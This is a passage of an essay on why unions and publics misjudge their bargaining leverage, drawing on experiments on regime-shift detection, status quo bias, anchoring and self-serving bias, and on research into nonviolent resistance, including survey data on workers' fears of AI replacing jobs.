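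More than four in five people also gave an answer on how the number of fish species had changed, although this was the hardest of the three changes to observe.

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, Moore and colleagues (2019) studied how quickly people get used to change. They used social media posts to estimate how fast people stop remarking on unusual temperatures, and concluded that this happens quickly. However, people who no longer post about a hot June may still know that it is hot, and may only think that it is no longer news.

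Suppose a union's strength starts at 100 and falls by 3 points a year, and a member who can see this number compares it each year with the average of the previous five. The current figure would always be 9 points below that average. After 20 years the union would have lost 60 points, but the decline would feel no larger than it did in the sixth year. The member would be reacting to the speed of the decline, and would feel more alarm only if it sped up.

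### Frozen lakes and temperature curves

If people react to speed more than to accumulated loss, how a trend is presented may affect how serious it seems. Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this in experiments with 799 people, reported in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). In one experiment, participants read about a fictional town where people traditionally skated on the lake in winter. Some then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, while others saw a record of whether the lake had frozen in each of those winters. The researchers made the trend equally strong in both sets of data.

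People who saw the lake record rated climate change's impact on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 among those who saw temperatures, according to SciComm Bites' *Graphs that make the frog jump*. With data from real lakes, the averages were 7.8 and 6.7. Across the experiments the difference was 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. If the ratings followed a bell curve, someone from the lake group would give a higher rating than someone from the temperature group about 61% of the time. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account of the project, adds that the lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, though only the other group had seen temperature data.

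Liu and colleagues traced part of the effect to an illusion of sudden change. In a follow-up with 398 people, they asked whether the pattern had shifted noticeably at some point. SciComm Bites reports that 73% of those who saw the lake record thought it had, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The lake group also agreed more closely on when the shift had happened. The change was gradual, but it looks sudden when a run of frozen winters is followed by a run of ice-free ones.

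One research team describes public indifference to slow warming as the boiling-frog effect, after the story that a frog in gradually heated water will stay there until it dies. The story is false. Real frogs try to get out as the water warms, so the case for human indifference has to rest on experiments with people.

A list of strikes won and lost is also a yes-or-no record, and it may create the same illusion. The controllers' defeat, for example, can look like a sudden turning point, although the change had begun decades earlier. But at a plant where every task is a bottleneck, a sudden break in the record could reflect a sudden collapse in bargaining power. Someone looking only at the results would have trouble telling such a collapse from a steady decline that had finally led to a defeat.

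### The two urns

A union that may already have lost its leverage faces a somewhat different problem from someone looking at a graph, because it has to use signs that could mislead it to judge whether a hidden change has happened. Massey and Wu (2005) built an experiment around this problem in *Detecting Regime Shifts*.

Researchers recruited 40 people at the University of Chicago and told them about two urns simulated on a computer. One held mostly red balls and the other mostly blue. Each round began with the red urn. Before each draw the computer might switch to the blue urn, and if it did, it stayed there for the rest of the round. Participants watched ten draws per round. After each ball they stated the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned or lost up to ten cents depending on how accurate they were. Each person played 18 rounds.

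Massey and Wu varied the chance of a switch before each draw (2%, 5%, 10% or 20%) and how much the urns differed. Each urn held 60 balls of one colour to 40 of the other, 75 to 25, or 90 to 10. The blue urn was therefore 1.5, 3 or 9 times as likely as the red urn to produce a blue ball. Participants could see the chance of a switch and the mix of balls on the screen throughout the round, so they had everything they needed to work out the correct answer.

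Let o be the odds, before a draw, that the switch has already happened, q the chance of a switch before that draw, and d the number of times likelier a blue ball is from the blue urn. After a blue ball, Bayes' rule gives new odds of

d × (o + q)/(1 − q).

After a red ball, one divides by d instead of multiplying. Suppose q is 10% and the urns are 90 to 10. The first blue ball makes the odds 9 × 0.1/0.9 = 1, or a probability of 50%. A second makes them 9 × 1.1/0.9 = 11, or 92%. If q is 5% and the urns are 60 to 40, the same two blue balls give probabilities of only 7% and 17%, so the right conclusion depends on q and the mix of balls in the urns as well as on the balls drawn.

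Massey and Wu expected participants to focus on the balls and give too little weight to how likely change was and how reliable the balls were as signals. They called this system neglect. Someone who reacts much the same way in every game will react too little when change is likely and the signals are precise, and too much when change is rare and the signals are noisy.

The raw answers support the prediction about underreaction better than the one about overreaction. Where change was most likely and the urns most distinct, a blue ball should have raised participants' estimates by about 23 percentage points but raised them by only 12. Where change was least likely and the urns most similar, it should have raised them by about 6 points but raised them by 2, an error that is smaller in points but larger in proportion. Participants underreacted in 11 of the 12 combinations.

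Massey and Wu found clearer evidence by fitting a model to the answers to estimate the values that participants acted as if they believed. Participants treated a 2% chance of a switch as about 3%, and a 20% chance as about 10%. They treated a blue ball from the most similar urns as about twice as likely after a switch, when it was actually 1.5 times as likely, and one from the most distinct urns as between five and six times as likely, when it was actually nine times as likely. They adjusted to these differences in the right direction but not nearly far enough. Massey and Wu found the same tendency in two further experiments, one of which they designed to rule out random error as the cause.

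Practice helps only a little. Li, Massey and Wu (2013), in *Learning to Detect Change*, gave 240 people 20 rounds of a single version of the game and told them after each round when the switch had happened. This time people did overreact, on average, when change was rare and the urns were similar. Their earnings rose from 84% of a perfect player's in the first rounds to 87% in the last. People learned most when the signals were precise, and less in games where a red ball often followed a blue one, because that made the blue ball look like a false alarm.

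The same pattern appeared in a recent brain-imaging experiment. Its 30 main participants treated a 1% chance of a switch as almost 4%, and a 10% chance as 6.5%. Activity in one network of brain regions varied with how sensitive each person was to the reliability of the balls, while activity in a separate region at the front of the brain varied with sensitivity to the chance of a switch. The two kinds of neglect may have partly separate causes, but the scans cannot measure how strong either would be outside the laboratory.

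### What carries over to bargaining power

Shifting baselines are only an analogy for lost leverage, and they do not explain why workers start strikes that fail. A young fisher in Brazil knows from daily experience how rare the shark is and is mistaken only about the past. A worker whose baseline had shifted in the same way would be realistic about what a strike could achieve now but would not know that it had once achieved more. That worker would accept poor terms without feeling any loss, rather than walk out expecting to win. Status quo bias, a preference for an arrangement merely because it is the current one, might make acceptance easier.

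The air traffic controllers seem to have made the reverse mistake. They relied on the precedent of the early 1970s, when the government took fired controllers back, and did not update their baseline. The same union can make both mistakes, for example if its members have forgotten how good their grandparents' contracts were while its leaders still plan strikes as their grandparents did.

Past bargaining power is harder to check than past weather, because there is no comparable record of a threat that nobody has tested. Anyone who doubts their memory of past winters can look up the temperatures, which were measured whether or not anyone was worried about the climate. Soga and Gaston recommend giving people accurate information about past conditions where nature cannot soon recover. A historian of bargaining power can find out how many people worked at a refinery in 1955, but can only estimate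 how much of it would have run without them.

The lake experiments have the same limitation. A lake either freezes or doesn't each winter, so 80 years produce 80 observations, while a union might strike three times in that period. A clearer graph helps only if there are data to plot. The experiments do suggest that people would pay more attention to yes-or-no indicators of strike power, if anyone collected them, than to a slowly falling percentage.

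The urn experiments are the most relevant to this problem because the game has nearly the same structure. A plant that managers have become able to run themselves resembles the blue urn, since the change is hidden and usually permanent. But unlike the players, a union isn't told how likely it is to lose its leverage each year or how much weight to give a particular sign. A year without a strike is also much weaker evidence than even the least informative balls that Massey and Wu used. Their results are therefore better evidence of how people react to bad news than of what they conclude when there is no news.

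System neglect would also distort the estimate during quiet years. If the yearly chance of losing leverage rose to 20%, perhaps because automation had sped up, the probability of having lost it within five years would be 67%. Someone who treated that 20% as 10%, as Massey and Wu's participants did, would estimate 41%.

### When to expect false alarm

System neglect predicts that unions will be complacent in fast-changing industries and falsely alarmed in slow-changing ones. The earlier bargaining example shows when this error would matter. In that example, a union that is unsure whether it still has leverage should make a high demand if the chance that it does is above one in four, and a low demand otherwise.

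Suppose two unions each start out thinking there is a 10% chance that their leverage has gone. One works in a fast-changing industry and gets a single strong sign, such as a rival company restarting a similar plant without its strikers. The other works in a stable industry and gets one weak sign a year for four years, such as poor attendance at meetings or a discouraging news story. The table compares the conclusions the unions should reach with those they would reach if they misjudged the odds as much as Massey and Wu's participants typically did.

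| | Fast-changing industry, one strong sign | Stable industry, four weak signs |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of losing leverage | 20% | 2% |
| How much likelier each sign is if leverage has gone | 9 times | 1.5 times |
| Correct probability that it has gone | 78% | 46% |
| Probability with typical misjudgement | 57% | 78% |
| Best demand | Low | High |
| Demand the union would make | High | Low |

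The first union asks for too much and risks a strike it will probably lose. The second gives up leverage it more likely than not still has. Both cases are close to the one-in-four cutoff, and with many other figures the same misjudgement would not change the union's demand. But the second error would be much harder to discover, because a union that asks for little and gets it has no failed strike to learn from.

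The unions struck Shell despite the warnings from Standard Oil of Indiana and Gulf. This seems to fit the first column, but the unions may also have understood the odds and expected them to get worse.

Examples of false alarms are harder to identify. Observers who expected the assembly line to destroy labour movements were too pessimistic, but manufacturing was changing rapidly, so system neglect would have led them to react too little. They mistook a new source of strength for a sign of weakness. Participants in an urn experiment cannot make this error, because they always know what a blue ball means.

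## Why workers and unions misjudge their own position

The players in the urn experiments had no reason to prefer one urn to the other. Workers and union leaders have a lot to lose if their leverage has gone. They are also used to a certain wage and committed to one side of a dispute. These circumstances can lead people to expect too much from a strike, but can also make them think they are weaker than they are.

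### Preferring the present and expecting it to last

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard. One question asked them to imagine inheriting money and choosing among four investments. Some were told the inheritance was cash. Others were told it was already mostly in one of the four investments and that they could move it at almost no cost. Among those with cash, 32% chose municipal bonds, compared with 47% of those whose inheritance was already mostly in municipal bonds and 21% of those whose inheritance was mostly in another investment.

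Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised all their questions of this kind in one formula. If a share n of people choose an option when nothing is yet in place, about 0.17 + 0.83n choose it when it is the existing arrangement, and about 0.83n choose it when something else is. An option that half of people would choose when nothing is in place is therefore chosen by about 59% when it is the existing arrangement.

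Suppose a union's members vote on whether to give up their work rules in return for a job guarantee. By this formula, the trade would win half the votes only if about 60% of members would choose the guarantee when they had neither to begin with. But this is a long extrapolation from the student data. The students earned nothing for their answers, and only 31 of the 54 individual comparisons were significant even at the lenient 10% level.

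Harvard employees had more at stake. They could switch health plans every year, but in most years fewer than 4% did. Among those aged 42 to 51, 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980 were in the long-established Blue Cross plan, compared with 23% of those who had first enrolled in 1985 or 1986. Some of the earlier enrollees may have wanted to keep their doctors. But when Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that let them do so, about 5% of all enrollees moved to it from the old one within a year.

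Evidence from a pension fund for teachers is weaker. Only 28% of the members it surveyed had ever changed how they split their contributions between stocks and bonds, though changing was free and they had belonged to the fund for 12 years on average. But new members chose similar splits to old ones, so most of the old members may have been content with theirs.

None of these people had to believe anything false to stay where they were. A worker can prefer the present contract and still know that it won't last, whereas a worker who dislikes it but is sure it will last is wrong about the future.

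Another of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments shows the difference. Students decided how many aircraft an airline should lease in each of two years, after reading a forecast of each year's business conditions. When the first year's forecast was bad, 62% leased a large fleet. When the same bad forecast followed a good year, 79% did, staying close to their earlier choice even though switching was free. The effect was not reliable, since two of the four versions of this experiment gave no significant result and one of those pointed slightly the other way.

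Status quo bias therefore better explains why people fail to act on a decline they can see than why they fail to see it. It supports the rival explanation, that workers know they are losing leverage and do nothing. The status quo can hide a decline only if it affects people's beliefs as well as their preferences.

There is some evidence that people start from a familiar number and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Samuelson and Zeckhauser asked students to play a water commissioner dividing a limited supply between a town and its farmers during a drought. When the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000 acre-feet, the students gave it 153,000 on average, and when the previous figure was 300,000, they gave it 200,000. Although the question included plenty of information about each side's needs, almost a quarter of the difference between the old allocations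 carried over into the new ones.

### Guessing what other employers would pay

Workers anchor on their own wages when they estimate what they could earn elsewhere. In *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options*, Jäger, Roth and colleagues asked a representative sample of German employees in 2019 how their pay would change if they had to leave their job and find another in the same occupation within three months. The researchers then used administrative records to see what had happened to people who left the same employers. They focused on those who had been unemployed before starting a new job, because those people had probably not left by choice.

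Workers whose pay would change by 10% if they left their employer expected a change of only about 1%. Most workers thought they would earn roughly what they already earned, even at companies where people who left regularly earned much more or much less. They also overestimated how typical their pay was. About 56% placed it in the middle fifth for their occupation, where only 21% belonged.

The error matters most at companies that pay badly. At employers around the 25th percentile of pay for comparable workers, employees underestimated what they could earn elsewhere by about 10 percentage points. These workers have more marketplace power than they realise, because they could credibly threaten to leave. This is hard to reconcile with any general theory that workers are overconfident.

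Workers' ignorance about other employers is an old problem. Jäger and colleagues cite a late-1940s survey of about 1,000 manual workers in New Haven, Connecticut, which found that very few knew what they could earn at other plants. Anchoring need not be irrational, since people who know little about pay elsewhere can reasonably treat their own pay as a clue. But recent experience of the job market does not seem to correct the mistake, because employees who had been in their jobs for a shorter time than most made much the same one.

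Pay information helps workers judge their own position more accurately. In an online experiment with about 2,400 full-time employees in Germany, Jäger and colleagues showed a random half the average pay of similar workers in their area. Those who saw the figure corrected their beliefs about what similar workers earn, and then about their own prospects. Each 10-point rise in the pay they expected elsewhere raised their stated chance of quitting by 2.6 percentage points. Jäger and colleagues estimate that correcting beliefs at the low-paying companies would increase the number who quit by about 11%. However, they measured only stated intentions, minutes after people saw the figure.

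The same habit can also make workers overconfident. Suppose a worker earns 50 and could earn the same elsewhere. New software then cuts what other employers would pay for the work to 30, while a contract keeps the worker's own pay at 50. If the worker anchored as strongly as the Germans in the survey, they would guess that other employers pay about 48. That guess would have been close a month earlier, but it is now about 18 too high. People who judge their leverage by their pay will therefore be late to notice when they lose it.

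This is an extrapolation, because Jäger and colleagues compared workers at different companies and did not follow the same workers as their prospects got worse. They also asked what each person could get by leaving individually, while the power of a strike depends on what the employer loses when everyone stops working. A worker could be quite wrong about their own options elsewhere and still be right about how much a strike would hurt the employer.

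### What each side expects if talks fail

People who negotiate on behalf of one side tend to err in that side's favour. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 business students negotiate in pairs over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. Both students in a pair read the same 27 pages about the case, and both knew this. They had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and each lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed, the driver had to pay the amount a judge had already set, $30,560. Before the talks, each student guessed the judge's figure and could earn a reward for accuracy.

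In earlier experiments with this case, the motorcyclists' guesses were almost twice as high as the drivers'. Here the two sides' guesses differed by an average of about $6,600 in pairs that settled and about $41,800 in pairs that did not.

The judge's award determines what each side gets if talks fail, as a strike does in wage talks. Suppose an employer and a union are dividing 100, and a strike would destroy 20 and leave each side with 40. If the union expects to get 55 from a strike and the employer expects 50, no deal can satisfy both, because they would need 105. The union has overestimated by 15 and the employer by 10, and a strike follows whenever the two errors together exceed the amount the strike would destroy.

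Automation makes such strikes more likely. If new equipment kept so much of the plant running that a strike destroyed only 8, errors of 5 on each side would be enough to cause one. The union would not have to be more overconfident than before, or than the employer. But it would lose more of these strikes if it had not noticed the equipment.

A wide gap between guesses might be a symptom of stubbornness rather than a cause of failed talks. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes a 1995 version of the experiment that addressed this. Some students learned which side they were on before reading about the case, and others only after reading about it and making their guesses. Stubborn people should have been equally common in both groups. But more pairs failed to settle when students knew their side from the start, apparently because it is easier to read evidence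 in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate later. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got broadly similar results.

Union negotiators always know which side they are on, as the more biased group did. They also have worse evidence than the students, who had a complete file of 27 agreed pages, because no such file exists on questions like how long the managers could run the plant.

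Babcock and colleagues also found a remedy. They had about half of their pairs list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Only one of these 23 pairs (4%) failed to settle, compared with nine of the other 26 (35%), and the average gap between their guesses was about $4,700, compared with $21,800. The sample was small, but the effect was large. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponents to show it but thought they were immune themselves. Samuelson and Zeckhauser got the same reaction when they explained status quo bias to their students.

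Bias can also affect what people think they deserve. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten. People who imagined having worked ten hours thought fair pay for themselves was about $35, while those who imagined having worked seven thought the other person should get about $30. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) reports a similar bias in a bargaining game where failing to agree led to a strike that cost both sides money.

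Teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania showed the same tendency outside the laboratory. Negotiators use pay in comparable districts to argue for or against a raise, and *Choosing the Wrong Pond* (Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein, 1996) examined which districts each side considered comparable. According to Scientific American, the researchers wrote to board presidents and union heads to ask for a fair list. The boards consistently named districts that paid teachers little, while the unions named districts with higher salaries. Strikes were more common where the two lists differed more.

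Autor points out some limits of this study. Respondents might have named convenient districts tactically, without believing in them. Something else, such as years of bad relations, could also have caused both the one-sided lists and the strikes.

The Pennsylvania study is good evidence that the two sides disagree about what is fair, but much weaker evidence that either misjudges its strength. A union can choose a flattering comparison and still know exactly how little a strike would achieve. It might strike anyway, because its members would rather lose pay than accept an offer they think insulting. The lawsuit experiments come closer to testing whether people misjudge their strength, because the students had to predict what would happen without a deal.

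Anchoring and self-serving judgement push many workers' estimates in opposite directions. A badly paid cashier may underestimate what another shop would pay because they anchor on their current wage. As a member of the union's bargaining committee, the same cashier may overestimate what a strike would win because they have a side to defend in that dispute.

### Fears for one's own job and for everyone's

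People might also accept that workers in general are losing leverage but think that they themselves are not. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Among those in work, 37% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their own job within ten years, and 60% thought it unlikely.

Jacobs also put the answers about AI's personal and wider effects on a common scale. British and American workers expected AI to be worse for society than for themselves. Danish and especially Indian workers expected it to be better for society than for themselves. The Danes were the least afraid of losing their own jobs, but they were even more hopeful about the country. The Indian sample came from an online survey and consisted mostly of graduates in office jobs, so it represents Indian workers in general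 poorly.

The survey's personal and societal scores cover different things, so a gap between them is not a direct contradiction. The personal score includes questions about the worker's industry, while the score for society includes the economy and national politics. An American who expects AI to damage politics but leave accountants in work may be right on both points. The answers would conflict if a representative group of workers put their own chance of being replaced at 25% on average but expected 40% of all jobs to go, because the average of their individual chances is the share of jobs they should expect to disappear.

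Workers' fears also appear to match the actual risks fairly well. About 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was likely to replace them, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Jacobs notes that this fits current evidence on which occupations are most exposed to AI. In this respect, workers were better informed than we would expect if they all assumed they were exceptions.

Workers can correctly predict that they will keep their jobs and still not notice that they are losing leverage. The 60% who expect to keep their jobs could all be right and still find that their employers can use AI to get through a strike.

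Fear of AI may itself weaken workers' bargaining power. Jacobs asked workers what guaranteed income, as a percentage of their salary, would persuade them to quit. Those whose perceived threat from AI was one standard deviation higher, a moderate difference, would accept two to four percentage points less. Jacobs warns that pessimism might cause both the fear and the lower figure. But if fear does lower what people will accept, workers who overestimate the threat could give up some of their bargaining power before AI has reduced it.

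### What leaders can afford to admit

A union leader who judges the union's position correctly may have good reason to keep quiet about it. On the earlier figures, an employer that would lose valuable customers in a strike should provoke one only if it is at least 72% sure that the union can no longer hurt it. Suppose it is 60% sure. If the union's president tells a members' meeting that the plant could probably run without them, the employer will hear of it and may become sure enough to provoke a strike that the members cannot win.

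Leaders of weak unions usually claim to be strong, just as leaders of strong unions do. If strong unions' leaders always make this claim and weak unions' leaders make it 95% of the time, hearing it should lower a listener's estimate that the union is weak from 50% to only 49%. Bluffing is a sensible way to treat an opponent, but the members hear the same speeches. Their leaders cannot easily warn them without also revealing the weakness to the employer. Listing the union's weaknesses, the exercise that worked so well for the business students, would be dangerous because the employer might see the list.

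Union elections add to the pressure. Members who remember winning a strike may mistake a leader's caution for timidity, and a rival can promise to fight. Samuelson and Zeckhauser observe that people in organisations may stick to an earlier decision because reversing it suggests that they were wrong. A president who has told members for ten years that management fears them would find it awkward to say that it no longer does. The members who saw the old tactics work are also the most likely to speak up for them.

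Union leaders don't always judge their union's strength better than their members do, and they don't always overstate it. In 1981 the president of the air traffic controllers' union accepted the government's first offer, but the members rejected it. A leader who wants members to approve a modest contract has a reason to stress how little a strike would win, and one who wants new members or a change in the law may describe the union as under threat.

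Employers also exaggerate, which makes their honest warnings harder to recognise. The union officials who doubted Shell's production figures had good reason to distrust an employer's claims, but Shell turned out to be mostly right.

George Meany, who led the AFL-CIO from 1955 to 1979, is the usual example of a complacent union leader. By most accounts, he said in the early 1970s that he had stopped worrying about the size of union membership, although the share of American workers in unions had been falling for years. He plainly knew about the decline, so the remark does not show that he missed it. He may have thought that having well-placed members mattered more than having many, which was a defensible view of bargaining power at the time. He may also have been content with the unions as they were, or unwilling to sound worried in front of employers and politicians. The remark is evidence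 of how strong he thought the unions were only if the first explanation is right, and a historian would have to check that against what he told his own staff.

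## Mass refusal against governments

Unlike a union, which faces one employer, a public that refuses to cooperate faces a government with police, courts and an army. In his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, written in the mid-sixteenth century, the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that even such a government depends on the people it commands. He wrote that a tyrant has no eyes to watch his subjects and no hands to beat them except the ones they lend him, so they could bring him down without attacking him, by withdrawing their support.

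### Why rulers need obedience

The American political scientist Gene Sharp turned this idea into a theory of how to resist. In *Social Power and Political Freedom* (1980), he argued that a ruler's power comes from other people. Officials carry out decisions, workers and taxpayers supply goods and money, and soldiers and police punish anyone who disobeys. Sharp therefore rejected the usual picture of a ruler's power as a granite mountain that only a war or a violent revolution could damage. A ruler can have the police arrest people who refuse to pay taxes, but if the police also refuse to obey, the ruler loses the means of ending everyone else's refusal. Ackerman and Merriman argue in *A Checklist for Ending Tyranny* (2015) that authoritarian regimes need wide obedience even from the populations they oppress.

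The main objection is that some rulers do not need the people they repress. An army that wants a territory without its inhabitants loses nothing if they stop working. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Suppose two governments each spend 100 a year. One raises 80 from taxes, and the other raises 10 from taxes and 90 from oil. If half the taxpayers refuse to pay, the first government loses 40 and the second loses 5.

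The peace researcher Johan Galtung proposed a way around this, the "great chain of nonviolence", in which people whom a ruler can do without try to win over people whom the ruler needs. Civilresistance.info, an online guide to the literature, describes it as addressing the social distance between oppressors and oppressed. South Africa is a partial example. Chenoweth notes in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that many white business owners came to support the anti-apartheid movement after strikes and boycotts led by Black South Africans, along with global sanctions. But the approach works only while the people who are won over remain willing to use their leverage.

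Other critics question whether obedience amounts to consent. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, argues that describing politics in terms of rulers and subjects leaves out structures such as capitalism, patriarchy and bureaucracy. McGuinness (1993), in an article of the same title, argues that men's power over women does not rest on consent in several important ways. This is a good objection to calling obedience voluntary, but it weakens the claim about leverage less, because people who never agreed to an arrangement may still be the ones who keep it running.

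### Ten people and one threshold

Even where a ruler does need the public, nobody knows in advance how many people would join a refusal. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a model of revolution around this uncertainty. He assumed that each person deciding which side to support in public weighs the reward or punishment from others, which depends on how many people are already on that side, and the discomfort of saying something they do not believe. Hiding one's real political views because stating them is risky is called preference falsification.

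Let x be a person's private view, from 0 for complete support of the government to 1 for complete support of the opposition. Let S be the share of the public that the person expects to back the opposition openly. In the model, backing the government is worth

f(1 − S) + N(1 − x),

and backing the opposition is worth

F(S) + N(x).

The functions f and F give the social rewards of each side, and N gives the satisfaction of being honest. In the simplest case, each function equals the number in its brackets, and the person changes sides once S reaches 1 − x. Someone with a private view of 0.8 therefore looks loyal until a fifth of the public is in open opposition. The calculation leaves out whether the revolution would be good for this person, because one person's choice has almost no effect on whether it happens.

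Suppose ten people will each protest once they see a certain number of others protesting. Their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first person protests alone, and nobody follows because everyone else needs to see at least two protesters. Then a policeman insults the second person, whose threshold drops from 2 to 1. The second person joins the first, the third sees two protesters and joins them, and so on until all ten are protesting. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5, a change that even a very good opinion poll would probably miss.

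A much angrier group might not protest at all. If all ten people had a threshold of 1, each would join as soon as one other person protested, but nobody would go first. The group would look as obedient, both to outsiders and to its own members, as one that supported the government.

Kuran uses this to explain why revolutions surprise the people with most reason to expect them. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and 16 months later he fled the country. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, said publicly that the monarchy was about to fall but told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out. In early 1917, weeks before the tsar fell, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that his generation would die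 before the revolution reached Russia.

This is the strongest case against assuming that publics overrate their own power. Each of the ten people sees nine apparently loyal neighbours and concludes that resistance is hopeless. Unions have less of this problem because they can hold a secret ballot before a strike. The air traffic controllers knew fairly accurately how many of their colleagues would walk out, but misjudged what would follow.

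Kuran deliberately studied only revolutions that nobody expected, so his cases cannot show how often people expect a revolution that never comes. There is no matching list of forgotten protests whose organisers were sure they would topple a government. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, also warns that simple threshold models are far removed from events like the Arab Spring. For example, people probably respond more to friends and colleagues than to the total size of a crowd, so two towns with identical thresholds could behave quite differently.

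Some wider evidence suggests that popular uprisings are unusually hard to foresee. According to Chenoweth and Stephan (2016), scholars can predict coups and armed rebellions fairly well, but a 2015 test of general theories of mass uprisings found that few could predict where nonviolent campaigns would start.

The model also omits how much mass refusal would harm the ruler. Leverage depends on that harm as well as on how many people would refuse, and a public could overestimate the harm while underestimating the number of people.

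### How often mass refusal works

The best-known evidence on how often mass refusal succeeds comes from a database that the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan began building in 2006. It covers campaigns to remove a national leader or win territorial independence. A campaign counts as a success if it achieves that goal within a year of its peak. Chenoweth reports that among campaigns that began and ended between 1900 and 2019, about 51% of the nonviolent ones succeeded outright, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

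The success rate of nonviolent campaigns stayed above 40% from the 1960s until about 2010, then fell sharply. Chenoweth's figures also show that the campaigns changed.

| | 1980s | 1990s | Since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Above 40% | 65% | Under 34% |
| Average share of the population taking part at the peak | 2% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Campaigns with a violent fringe | 30–35% | 30–35% | More than half |

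One possible explanation is that governments learned from earlier defeats. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) describes how police outside the presidential palace in Belgrade ignored an order to fire on demonstrators in 2000. Some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. Authoritarian governments have since trained soldiers and police to suppress the impulse to hold fire, purged officers whose loyalty was in doubt, and brought in foreign forces, as when Saudi Arabia sent troops to Bahrain and Russia sent them to Kazakhstan. Governments also infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, which makes repression easier to justify.

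Movements may also have weakened themselves. Social media lets organisers fill a square at a few days' notice, before they have built an organisation that could run a general strike or negotiate. A march shows how many people are unhappy, but unless it also stops work or blocks something important, it may put little pressure on the government.

In 2020 Chenoweth granted that governments may have become better at anticipating and suppressing such campaigns, but found the changes in the movements a more convincing explanation. Harvard Magazine reports that by 2025 Chenoweth was giving particular weight to the decline in defections, especially from the security forces. But the causes of defections are hard to identify. According to *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025), the evidence that nonviolence makes security forces more likely to defect is limited and mixed.

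The average success rate could also have fallen because activists started more nonviolent campaigns, 96 in the 2010s compared with 60 in the 2000s. Suppose that half of the 60 succeeded, and that the 2010s had 60 equally strong campaigns plus 36 hasty ones with a 10% chance each. The overall rate would fall from 50% to 35%, even though well-prepared campaigns were as strong as before. Chenoweth considered an explanation of this kind but doubted it, because armed revolts have become rarer and less successful.

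Newer figures are hard to compare with these. Chenoweth and Cebul (2026), in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*, count 91 successes among 199 nonviolent campaigns from 1990 to 2020, or 46%, but that average covers both the best decade on record and one of the worst. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab says that movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90% of cases since 2010.

The youth protests of 2025 had mixed results. In Nepal the government fell after a crowd burned down parliament, and activists chose an interim government in discussions on the chat platform Discord. Protesters in Madagascar also brought down their president, but the army took power. In Tanzania, a crackdown after the election killed more than 1,000 people, according to Chenoweth and Cebul.

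The evidence that peaceful campaigns do better than violent ones is now in dispute. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the data behind Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). They found that the book misreported some results in ways that favoured its argument, and that others did not hold under modest changes to the statistical models. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026. The title of their August working paper, listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects*, describes the evidence as "surprisingly strong".

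This dispute matters less for the question of decline, which only requires comparing peaceful campaigns with earlier peaceful ones. But the trend depends on the same researchers' judgements about what counts as a campaign or a success.

### Six years to notice

In January 2016, Chenoweth and Stephan wrote in the *Washington Post* about the fall in the success rate, which then stood at 30% for the decade. Chenoweth (2016) called the decline sudden and puzzling in a policy brief, *The Rise of Nonviolent Resistance*. If the decline began around 2010, the specialists with the best data took up to six years to report it.

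It would have been hard to detect the decline much faster. A drop in the true success rate from 50% to 33% would exceed two standard errors, a common test for ruling out chance, only after about 35 campaigns. About ten campaigns began each year in the 2010s, so reaching that number would take three and a half years, plus up to a year to see whether the last campaigns succeed. A union that strikes once a decade would need about 350 years to collect as much evidence about its own strikes.

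People who followed the news may have had the opposite impression. In the example with 36 hasty campaigns, the success rate drops by 15 points, but the number of governments that fall rises from 30 to about 34, and each fall is front-page news.

Activists continued to spread an older and more hopeful finding by Chenoweth, that governments almost always gave way when at least 3.5% of the population took part in a campaign's peak event. The figure circulated widely on American social media in early 2025, and one organiser told Harvard Magazine it had become "kind of a golden rule". Chenoweth calls it only a rule of thumb, because movements in Bahrain and Brunei passed 3.5% and still lost. Like the air traffic controllers' 80% rule, it measures turnout but not how much that turnout would hurt the other side.

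### Iceland's day off

On 24 October 1975, about 90% of Icelandic women stopped doing paid work, housework and childcare for a day. The Red Stockings, a radical group, had first proposed a strike, but organisers from across the political spectrum agreed to call it a day off, which sounded less threatening and gave employers less reason to punish anyone. In Kuran's terms, the new name lowered everybody's threshold for joining. About 25,000 women gathered in Reykjavík, more than a tenth of the country's population of roughly 220,000.

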